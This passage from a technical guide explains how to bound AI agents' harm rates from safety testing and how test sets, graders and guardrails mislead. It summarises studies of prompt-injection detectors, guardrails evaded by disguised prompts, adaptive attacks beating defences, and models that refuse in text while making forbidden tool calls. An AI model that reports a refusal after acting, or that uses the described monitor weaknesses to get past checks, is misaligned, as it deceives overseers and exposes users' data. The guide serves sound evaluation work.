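A clean result can't show where in that range the limit falls, because 300 harmless outcomes look the same whether or not repeats are independent. The tester needs a version that sometimes fails, such as the agent with its safeguard switched off. Suppose that version causes harm in 60 of the 300 runs. If repeats are independent, a scenario has no failures in its five runs with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so about 40 of the 60 scenarios should show at least one failure. If repeats are fully dependent, all the failures fall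 in 12 scenarios. A count near 12 means the firm should use the 4.9% limit.

This check is imperfect, because a safeguard may remove the scattered failures and leave the systematic ones. Knowing how failures arise helps the firm judge how much the repeats add. They add information when the model's random choices lead it down different paths, but almost none when the outcome depends on something the judge consistently misses. If the firm is unsure, it should count scenarios rather than repeats, since the 4.9% limit holds however strongly the repeats depend on each other.

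Even 60 may overstate the number of independent tests. If the firm made its scenarios by changing names and amounts in six templates, and all variants of a template end the same way, it has only six independent tests and the limit is 39%.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that shows how much dependence matters between successive tests. A system fails a share x of tests, and λ is the probability that another failure follows a failure. The chance of n clean tests is then

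(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

When λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. A system that fails 1% of tests, in runs that average five failures (λ = 0.8), has a 54% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, compared with 5% if its failures were independent. When λ is 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so the chance of passing all n tests is 1 − x, however large n is. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands would then have a probability of just under 0.9999 of passing any number of tests.

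### How risk grows over many tasks

A rate per task says little until someone states how many tasks the agent will do. If each task carries an independent chance p of harm, the chance of at least one harm over a horizon of H tasks has the same form as the earlier one for reasoning tokens:

1 − (1 − p)ᴴ.

An assistant that causes harm on 0.1% of tasks (p = 0.1%) has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once in 1,000 tasks (H = 1,000).

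The 300 clean tests do not rule out a harm rate of 1.0% per task, and at that rate 1,000 tasks would almost certainly include at least one harm. To claim with 95% confidence that the chance of any harm in H tasks is at most 5%, the firm needs about 58 × H clean tests, or roughly 58,000 for 1,000 tasks.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similarly cautious result by a different method. They start with a probability distribution meant to represent complete ignorance about the failure rate, then update it on a record with no failures. After a clean period of length t₀, the chance of surviving a further period t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again. If the period is measured in tasks, a system with 300 clean tasks has a 50% chance of completing another 300 without failure and only a 23% chance of completing another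 1,000.

Dependence between tasks affects whether harms occur together, but the expected number of harms is still pH, or one in the first example. Suppose all 1,000 emails use one template, and there is a 0.1% chance that the template exposes personal data. The chance of any leak is then 0.1% instead of 63%, but a leak would affect all 1,000 recipients. A firm that could survive one leak but not a thousand would prefer the independent case, despite its higher chance of some harm. The chance of at least one harm never exceeds pH, however the tasks depend on each other, so a designer can split a risk budget across steps.

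### Violations that build up within a task

Steps within a task are seldom independent, because an earlier step determines what a later one can damage. Reading a confidential file or sending an email is harmless by itself, but sending an email after reading the file may leak it. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, model how this risk builds up over steps. They ran a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, five to ten times each, for a total of 357 runs. After every step they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had seen, the most powerful kind of tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. They then used fixed rules to sort these records into five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated.

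They then estimated the probability of moving from each level to every other in one step, which gave them a Markov chain, a model in which the next level depends only on the present one. An agent at the safe level never moved directly to a violation. The published probabilities imply that an agent starting at the safe level has about a 5% chance of a violation within two steps and a 27% chance within five. A benchmark of very short tasks would therefore miss most of the risk in longer ones, and compounding a one-step rate would not recover it.

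From the mild level, the chance of a violation within five steps was 46.3% across all tasks. It was 85.1% in research and communication tasks, where the agent often has to send email, and below 5% in system administration and debugging. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only six of the 157 technical runs did. Because outcomes clustered by type of task, counting the 357 runs as independent tests would greatly exaggerate how much they show about new kinds of task.

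The clustering also affects the study's main result. A monitor that warns when the predicted risk passes a threshold caught 94.7% of the violating runs in a test set and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the others. A model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%. But the monitor has access to each task's category, and a rule that flags every communication and data-handling run before its first step would catch 180 of the 186 violating runs in the whole collection, or 97%, and wrongly flag 20 of the other 171, or 12%. Dhodapkar and Pishori divided their data by run, so the monitor had probably trained on other runs of most test tasks, and how well it would perform on unfamiliar tasks is still unknown.

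The labels depend on which tools the agent used, so an agent that sends an email after reading sensitive data could be counted as committing a violation even if it had removed that data. This may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks. The paper also states that every agent eventually commits a violation if it runs unsupervised forever. This follows from the paper's model, in which exposure to data and use of powerful tools can only accumulate, and not from observations of agents, which normally finish their task and stop.

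### The cost of claims about rare harm

The number of clean tests grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm.

| Claimed limit on the harm rate | Clean independent tests needed, 95% confidence | Chance of any harm in 1,000 independent tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9.5% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 2,995,731 | 0.1% |

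Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this limit would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure.

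Littlewood and Strigini, writing in the same year, concluded that someone with no prior evidence must observe a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. They did not regard the requirement as absurd, because even one failure per billion hours leaves about a 10% chance of a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They also showed that finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues, because the faults that cause frequent failures surface first and the rarer ones remain. In one command-and-control system, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the mean time to failure by a factor of less than four.

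Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than people, a test with an 80% chance of demonstrating it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so the fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without one, or two months, to show that its injury rate is no higher. Testing can therefore answer only some of the safety questions about a system in a practical amount of time.

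Butler and Finelli argue that redundancy does not get around the limit, because nobody can confirm by experiment that the redundant programs fail independently. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs and the system follows the majority, independent failures would make the system fail about three times in a trillion runs. Observing joint failures at such rates, they argue, would take as long as testing the whole system. They cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are hard for every version. The same applies to a firm that puts two judges in front of its email tool. If each misses 1% of leaks, the pair misses 0.01% only if their errors are unrelated, and it misses the full 1% if both fail on the same emails.

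These limits are not fixed. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely in use but that a tester can run quickly. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) reviews Littlewood and Strigini's argument after 20 years. In it, they deny having set a universal threshold and add that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible.

One hundred copies of an AI agent can complete three million one-minute tasks in about three weeks. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that with this much testing, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the evaluator recognises failures. The scenarios also need to vary. Even if an agent passed the same 60 scenarios three million times, its harm rate on new ones could still be as high as 4.9%.

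### Counting evidence from before the test

The bound assumes nothing is known about the assistant before testing, although its developer may have good reasons to expect a low harm rate. Bayesian inference can include such reasons because it starts with a probability for each possible rate, called a prior, and updates it on the test results. But a developer can rarely justify a whole prior, and when the tests produce no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior's exact shape.

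Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the system already meets an ambitious engineering goal, a failure rate of at most ε. The method then searches every prior that fits this statement for the one that gives the least support to the claim. After n clean tests, the confidence that the rate is at most b is

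θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

In this worst case, all the remaining doubt is assigned to a rate just above b, where an unacceptable system is most likely to pass the test.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues considered self-driving cars with a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers, and asked how many clean miles would show that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million clean miles instead of 275 million. One who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. The same arithmetic applies to the email assistant. If the goal is one leak in 100,000 tasks and the firm wants to show that the rate is at most one in 1,000, it needs about 750 clean tests if it starts out 90% confident in the goal, nearly 3,000 if 50% confident and about 5,200 if 10% confident.

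The saving comes entirely from θ, so the firm has to justify its value. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that the justification might come from a simple safety subsystem, without machine learning, that engineers can verify by established methods. Code that enforces a payment cap could provide this support, but a judge that looks for personal data could not. No number of clean tests can support a rate below ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

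Prior confidence also increases the amount of testing needed after a failure. In one example, a single death raises the required distance to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 243 million under the classical method. Updating the system also requires more testing. After 69 million clean miles with the old version, an assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe needs another 19 million miles, while one who is 80% sure needs about another 170 million.

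Critics can fairly question whether 90% confidence before testing is ever justified. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that must have a median life of a million hours but is tested for only a thousand. The assessor has to believe the system meets that requirement before the test, and the test adds almost no evidence. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that the expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents are "so often wrong". Prior evidence is therefore most useful for moderate claims, where test results can still outweigh it.

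Salako and Zhao extended the conservative method to cover doubts about whether tests are independent. If an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that successive tests tend to share an outcome, the worst-case confidence in the system rises as clean tests accumulate, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero. This is because a very long clean record becomes easier to explain by tests that are too easy, or by an evaluator that overlooks failures, than by a reliable system. The firm can address this doubt by planting known faults and showing that its tests expose them.

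### Forecasting from near misses

A yes-or-no result leaves out how close the agent came to causing harm. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that information to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. For each query, they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that one randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that looks safe may still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing that behaviour.

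The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability q of each test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log q), which rises as q rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to the share that matters in use, such as one query in 100,000.

As an invented example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 100,000 should therefore have a probability of about 10⁻¹·⁷, or 2%.

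Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the method underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. A developer can use forecasts this rough as a warning of a coming problem, but not as an upper limit, because about a third of them are too low.

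If each query in use receives one answer, and q is the chance that a query's answer is bad, then the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − q) terms. This can be high even when q is low for every query.

The forecast is reliable only if the tail of the distribution keeps the same shape beyond the data and ten queries are enough to reveal that shape. A separate kind of failure that no test query comes close to triggering would not affect the line. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. They checked forecasts for up to three orders of magnitude more queries than the test used, far fewer than the billions a popular model receives.

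The experiments covered text answers and multiple-choice questions. For an agent that calls tools, estimating one elicitation probability may mean repeating a whole task hundreds of times. The firm's five clean runs per scenario would give 60 estimates of zero, leaving nothing to extrapolate from. This method needs more repeats of each scenario, even though they hardly improve the bound for new scenarios.

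### The distribution behind every figure

Every formula in this section applies only to the distribution the tests were drawn from. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody could yet use tests at one site to predict its reliability at the other.

Therefore, even three million clean tests on requests from the firm's British staff would not by themselves establish an upper limit on the harm rate in the Warsaw office.

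## Checking whether the tests cover more than a narrow set of tasks

A test set often covers a narrower range of tasks than its name suggests. For example, a set labelled "prompt injection" may contain attacks from a few research groups, each with a recognisable style. A safeguard that has learned those styles can score well on the set but still miss an attack in a different style. Anyone who relies on a clean result therefore needs to know how wide a range of cases the tests were drawn from.

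### When test and training data share a source

Developers who train a detector usually pool several datasets, set aside a random part of the pool for testing and train on the rest. The detector is then tested on new items from the same datasets it was trained on. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters for linear probes that detect malicious prompts. These probes are simple classifiers that take as input a language model's internal activations as it processes a prompt.

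Fomin pooled about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and merged two of the datasets for testing, which left 17. Six of these contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. In those eleven, a probe can label prompts correctly just by recognizing which dataset they came from. For example, one harmless set consists of emails from the energy company Enron, which a probe can label correctly by their layout without learning anything about attacks.

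Leave-one-dataset-out testing takes this help away:

1. Remove one whole dataset from the pool.
2. Train the detector on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset that was missing.
4. Put that dataset back and repeat the procedure for the next one.

Fomin scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary testing and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing, which uses datasets excluded from training. It ranked 0.4% of pairs wrongly in the first test and 8.8% in the second. The ordinary AUC was therefore 8.4 points too high as an estimate for unfamiliar sources. Across four language models, it was 8.0 to 16.5 points too high.

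The aggregate does not show the large differences between datasets. On the six with an official test portion, the accuracy gap ranged from 1.2 points (97.9% against 96.7%) to 25.4 points (94.5% against 69.1%). Results for a single dataset also changed with the underlying language model. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of instructions hidden in tool outputs, without having trained on it, while the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. Ordinary testing did not reveal this difference, because both probes had near-perfect scores.

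To find out what a detector relied on, Fomin trained another version on "features", patterns that an auxiliary model extracts from the activations. Let w be a feature's weight in the full detector and w₍₋ᵢ₎ its weight after dataset i is removed. The retention score is the smallest ratio over all datasets:

r = minᵢ (w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w).

A feature that matters equally whichever dataset is missing has r close to 1. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its r was 0.5 or below, as it was for 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%). The share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Deleting all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features took over their role, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the training data, also failed to close the gap.

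The method works only if the datasets really differ. If two of them come from the same authors or the same generating program, holding one out for testing still leaves the other in the training data, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Fomin also warns against reading a small gap as a guarantee, because these tests don't include an attacker who adapts to the detector.

### New prompts for a safeguard that the buyer cannot retrain

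A buyer can test a vendor's safeguard on prompts the vendor has never seen, even though the buyer can seldom retrain it without one of its training datasets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports such a test of ten public guardrail models, which classify prompts as harmful or harmless. Of the 1,445 test prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate model overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

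Young's proposal that buyers judge guardrails mainly by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts would be a poor rule on its own, because a guardrail that decided by coin toss would lose none. The comparison also mixes the effect of unfamiliar prompts with the effect of a smaller share of harmless ones. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the 145 new ones, so many of a permissive model's correct answers on the public prompts come from letting harmless prompts through. Young's published totals can be used to calculate roughly what share of the harmful prompts each model caught, but only as a range, because they do not show how each model handled the ten harmless new prompts.

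| Guardrail model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's decline is real, but nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent 26-point loss comes from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the two test sets. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, and Granite-Guardian caught about half in both. A buyer who compares a safeguard's scores on two test sets should therefore ask for the miss rate and the false-block rate separately.

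The reason for Qwen3Guard's decline is less clear. The public prompts may have been in its training data, but Young could not establish this. The new prompts are also of a different kind, since most present a harmful aim as ordinary professional business. In one, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the vendor database. A guardrail that blocked this would also block real vendors. Young wrote the new prompts in styles that seemed likely to get past guardrails, so the 33.8% is not an estimate of accuracy on ordinary traffic. It does show that the 91.0% does not extend to disguised requests, which an assistant with access to email and payments is likely to receive.

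### Scores that need no judgment to earn

A test can draw on varied sources and still measure something other than safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audits four agent-safety benchmarks by running them on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records labeled unsafe).

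Consider a program that answers "unsafe" every time. Its recall is 1, and its precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe, here π = 0.527. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.690.

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The model o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records and scored 0.702, hardly better than the program that recognises none.

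Before testing any model, the evaluator runs the scorer on a few trivial policies, such as always answering "unsafe", always refusing or never calling a tool. This takes almost no effort. If one of them scores well, the evaluator needs a different measure. Balanced accuracy averages the share of safe records labelled correctly and the share of unsafe records labelled correctly, so a policy that always gives the same label scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

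Incompetence can also look like safety. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails counts as safe. In the audit, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, but it labelled 96% of R-Judge's safe records unsafe and had the second-lowest resistance to injected instructions. Its AgentHarm score does not show how often it refused and how often it tried and failed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of WASP, a test of web agents, call safety that results from such failures "security by incompetence". This protection may disappear when the vendor upgrades to a more capable model. An evaluator can check for incompetence by testing whether the agent completes harmless tasks of the same difficulty.

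### Benchmarks that disagree about which model is safer

Wang and colleagues found that the same 18 models ranked differently on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.89 out of 1 for resisting injected instructions and 0.31 for not carrying out harmful tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and 0.89. Recognising a danger in a record, ignoring a planted instruction and declining a harmful request are separate behaviours, so the disagreement doesn't discredit any of the three benchmarks. But a vendor cannot use a good score on one as evidence about another.

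Comparing only a few models can also suggest patterns that do not exist. Across seven models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.64 between recognising safe records and avoiding harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from the 18 showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Li and colleagues compared 12 models on four benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match. They obtained 0.10, and four unrelated rankings would average 0.25. They also classified 40 benchmarks that test how agents behave:

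- 34 run in sandboxes with simulated or isolated tools, and only five use containers with real software or live systems.
- 26 give the agent a small, fixed set of tools.
- 24 report no measure of usefulness, so an agent that refuses everything can pass.
- None is mainly about robustness, such as whether an agent behaves consistently when the wording changes.

No benchmark in the collection tests whether an agent forgets its safety instructions when it condenses a long history to save space. An assistant that works through a day's email may well do this. Li and colleagues add that more realistic benchmarks tend to report more unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones on similar risks. Those benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from realism.

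Tests agree more when they address the same behaviour. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, AgentHarm scores correlated at +0.72 with safety on a separate set of harmful prompts, after adjustment for the models' general knowledge. The estimate is based on 19 models and has a 95% interval of +0.17 to +0.97. A vendor who wants to show that a result extends beyond one benchmark can run a second benchmark, by different authors, that targets the same hazard.

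### Graders that overlook harm

A language model often judges whether each test run ended in harm. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared such a grader with a stricter method for simulated household robots. The stricter method used safety rules written in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, next or eventually. For example, the microwave must never be on with metal inside, and a stove that is on must eventually be switched off. A program checked every recorded run against these rules.

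The language model labelled 95% of the safe runs correctly but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, including runs where it flagged the wrong hazard. When Zhan and colleagues returned the verdicts to the robot's planner so it could try again, the share of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points with the program's feedback and by 5.2 with the language model's.

A grader with these error rates makes the reported harm rate almost useless. Let p be the true rate, s the share of harmful runs that the grader flags and f the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. The reported rate is

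s × p + f × (1 − p).

With s = 0.17 and f = 0.05, a true rate of 20% would be measured as 7.4%, and a true rate of 50% as 11%. Even if people check every alarm and dismiss the false ones, 300 apparently clean tests put an upper limit of about 5.8% on the true rate, rather than 1.0%. These figures are pessimistic when only the yes-or-no verdict matters, because they count an alarm about the wrong hazard as a miss.

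The error is most dangerous when the grader and the safeguard miss the same cases. Suppose the email assistant's judge, which misses personal data in Polish, also grades the test. The gate lets a Polish leak through and the grader marks the run as clean, so the report shows no such leaks however many occurred.

An evaluator can expose this by planting runs known to be harmful, some for each hazard, and counting how many the grader flags. If it flags all 60 leaks in a random sample, its miss rate on leaks of that kind is at most 4.9% with 95% confidence. If the sample contains only English leaks, the result doesn't show how often the grader misses leaks in Polish. Ordinary code can replace the model when the facts alone determine the answer. For example, a program can add up transfers without error, or search outgoing email for an invented customer number the tester placed in the records.

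Exact rules also have gaps. The program in *SENTINEL* can check only what the simulator represents and someone has written a rule for. Zhan and colleagues describe their method as detecting violations in sampled runs, with no guarantee of finding them all.

### Refusing in words while calling the tool

Many safety tests grade only what a model writes. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether models that refuse in text also refrain from using their tools. It gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. The tools returned records with planted personal data, and a program checked every call against a list of forbidden calls. The experiment produced 17,420 usable runs.

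In some runs, the model made a forbidden call and then refused the request in its final message, so a test that checked only the text would have passed these runs. All six models did this, in 219 of about 4,500 runs with manipulative or improper requests, even though the prompt told the model to verify that each call was authorised. When the prompt instead urged the model to use its tools, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused (79.3%). The share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7.2%.

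Some cases may be less serious than they sound, because the scored refusal comes after the last tool call. An agent may have opened the records, realised what they were and declined to pass them on. The benchmark treats opening them as the violation. A hospital would probably agree, but for a firm that worries only about disclosure, the more relevant figure is how often planted data appeared in the reply. With the cautious prompt, this happened in 1% to 33% of runs, depending on the model. The tools were imitations that returned everything regardless of the query, so the results show what the models attempted, not what a well-configured database would have allowed.

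Counting forbidden tool calls can also make an agent look safer than it is. With a neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other five models in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls 11% to 24% of the time. When the prompt urged DeepSeek V3.2 to use tools, its avoidance rate rose from 21% to 50%, mainly because it used them less. Evaluators should therefore also report results for the runs in which the agent used tools, along with its success on legitimate tasks.

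Safeguards built for chat may miss attacks on agents. Fomin found that Llama Guard caught 27% of the attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, and Prompt Guard 2, another classifier, caught 37%. A Llama model prompted to act as a judge caught 7%. Neither classifier accepts tool descriptions as input, so Fomin could not run them on attacks that depend on tool calls. In a separate comparison, rewording the judge's prompt raised detection as high as 93%. But that version also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset, so a firm could not use it to screen an email assistant.

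### A gain that carried over to an independent benchmark

Some improvements carry over to unfamiliar material. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) trained a small model called TrajSafe to monitor conversations in which a user works towards something harmful over several turns. Before each reply, TrajSafe either does nothing or gives the assistant an instruction, such as to ask about the user's purpose, leave out details, change direction or refuse.

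Its harmful training scenarios came from HarmBench and HEx-PHI. For an outside test, the researchers had a different language model turn AgentHarm tasks into conversation plans.

| Assistant and test source | Harmful conversations, no monitor | Harmful conversations, TrajSafe | Proportional reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, familiar source | 86.4% | 9.9% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AgentHarm | 73.1% | 15.4% | 79% |
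| Qwen3 4B, familiar source | 42.4% | 0.8% | 98% |
| Qwen3 4B, AgentHarm | 38.5% | 7.7% | 80% |

Most of the gain carried over, and TrajSafe still outperformed the strongest competing guardrail, which left 32.7% and 15.4% of the AgentHarm conversations harmful. TrajSafe had trained with a third assistant model, so its benefit also extended to assistants it had not worked with before. These results are better evidence of breadth than a high score on a random portion of the training pool.

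The outside test is small, though. All its percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 52, so 15.4% would mean eight harmful conversations, which is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 28%. Guo and colleagues also converted AgentHarm's tool tasks into text conversations, and the monitored assistants called no tools. The result therefore supports a claim about harmful advice but doesn't show whether an agent under the same monitor would make a forbidden tool call. The AgentHarm comparison covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure unnecessary refusals. The published rates of unnecessary refusal come from a benchmark that also supplied TrajSafe's harmless training requests, and they may therefore be lower than new users would see.

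### Building a coverage table

These checks show whether a particular result is narrower than it looks. A coverage table shows where a test set has few items or none, and a firm can draw one up before it runs any tests. For the email and payments assistant, the procedure has five steps:

1. List the harms that the safety claim covers.
2. For each harm, list the conditions that might change whether the safeguard catches it: the tool, the environment (such as the language or a slow bank connection) and the length of the task.
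3. Count the distinct scenarios in each combination, or cell. Leave out repeats and any scenario that somebody used to write or tune the safeguard.
4. Estimate what share of real tasks will fall in each cell.
5. Calculate the limit that each cell's tests support, then decide what to do about the weak cells.

Task length needs its own columns because risk builds up within a task, as it did in Dhodapkar and Pishori's model.

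Suppose the firm has run 520 tests of its three rules and found no violation. Together they put the 95% upper limit at 0.57%. Sorted into cells, they look like this:

| Harm | Tool | Environment | 1–5 tool calls | 6–20 tool calls | 21–40 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data reaches an unapproved recipient | Email | English text | 290 | 60 | 10 |
| Personal data reaches an unapproved recipient | Email | Polish text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
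| Transfers exceed the daily cap | Payments | Bank responds normally | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| Transfers exceed the daily cap | Payments | A request times out | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant sends after the user revokes access | Email | Access ends during the task | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Assistant sends after the user revokes access | Payments | Access ends during the task | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Four-fifths of the tests involve five tool calls or fewer. The only evidence about tasks of up to 40 calls comes from ten long tests, all of them English emails. Ten tests without harm are still consistent with a harm rate of up to 26%. The five tests with a timed-out payment are consistent with a rate of up to 45%, even though time-outs are known to cause agents to pay twice. The Polish row has no tests, so the harm rate there could be anything.

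The table also gives w, which is how many times more common a kind of task is in use than in the tests. Long English emails make up 10 of the 520 tests, or 1.9%. If they make up a fifth of real tasks, they are 10.4 times as common in use. If no other cell is more under-represented, the limit on the overall harm rate in use is 10.4 × 0.57%, or about 6%. This assumes that tasks within a cell are alike in testing and in use. If real tasks fall in an empty cell, as the Warsaw office's would, w has no upper bound and the 520 tests give no overall limit.

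Each 95% limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can be higher across the nine cells in the table that contain tests. To be 95% confident in all nine limits together, the firm can divide the 5% by nine and recalculate each limit. This raises the limit for the cell with 60 tests from 4.9% to 8.3%.

A full table soon needs too many tests to be practical. Three harms, two tools, four environments and three task lengths make 72 cells, and a limit of 1% in each would take 21,528 clean tests. The firm can merge two cells if it has a reason to think the safeguard works the same way in both. For example, code that adds up transfers never reads the text of a request, so English and Polish payment tests can share a cell. The firm has no such reason to merge cells for a judge that reads emails. The firm also needs a matching table of harmless tasks to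 measure the false-block rate.

Putting the same number of scenarios in every cell does not guarantee breadth either. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of planned coverage. It divides agents' failures into 16 types, gives each type 67 scenarios and limits how many may come from similar fields or use tools in similar ways. An agent that passed all 67 scenarios of one type would have an upper limit of 4.4% on its failure rate for that type. However, people wrote only seven of the 67, and a language model generated the other 60 from those seven and a written description. If every generated scenario had the same outcome as the example it most resembled, the limit would be 35%. That model, GPT-5.4, also played the attacker, built the simulated tools and served as the main grader, though Jia and colleagues checked its verdicts against other models and people.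 The firm should therefore record who or what wrote the scenarios in each cell.

The table will omit any hazard that nobody thought of. Leave-one-dataset-out testing suggests a way to estimate how much this matters. The firm tunes the safeguard without one row of the table, tests it on that row, and repeats this for each of the other rows. If the miss rate rises sharply whenever a row is left out of tuning, the firm should expect similarly high miss rates for hazards missing from the table.

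For each weak cell, the firm can write more tests, narrow the claim or restrict what the assistant may do. For example, a person could approve every Polish email until the Polish row has enough tests. When harm comes from mistakes, it makes sense to start with the cells that have the largest expected share of use. This works poorly against someone who wants to break the rules, because they can choose a cell with no tests.

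## Allowing for attackers and agents that respond to the test

Adding tasks to a fixed test set does not help when an attacker adapts to the safeguard, or when an agent responds to the test by behaving better than it does in actual use.

### Why an average over stored attacks is the wrong figure

Vendors often test for prompt injection by replaying a stored set of attacks that worked on earlier systems. This estimates the average success rate of attacks like those in the set. A real attacker can study the safeguard and learn from each attempt, and needs only one attack that is likely to succeed. The relevant figure is therefore the probability that a search finds a working attack within a stated budget.

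Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than the attacks used in its original tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In the original tests, the success rates against most of these defences were near zero.

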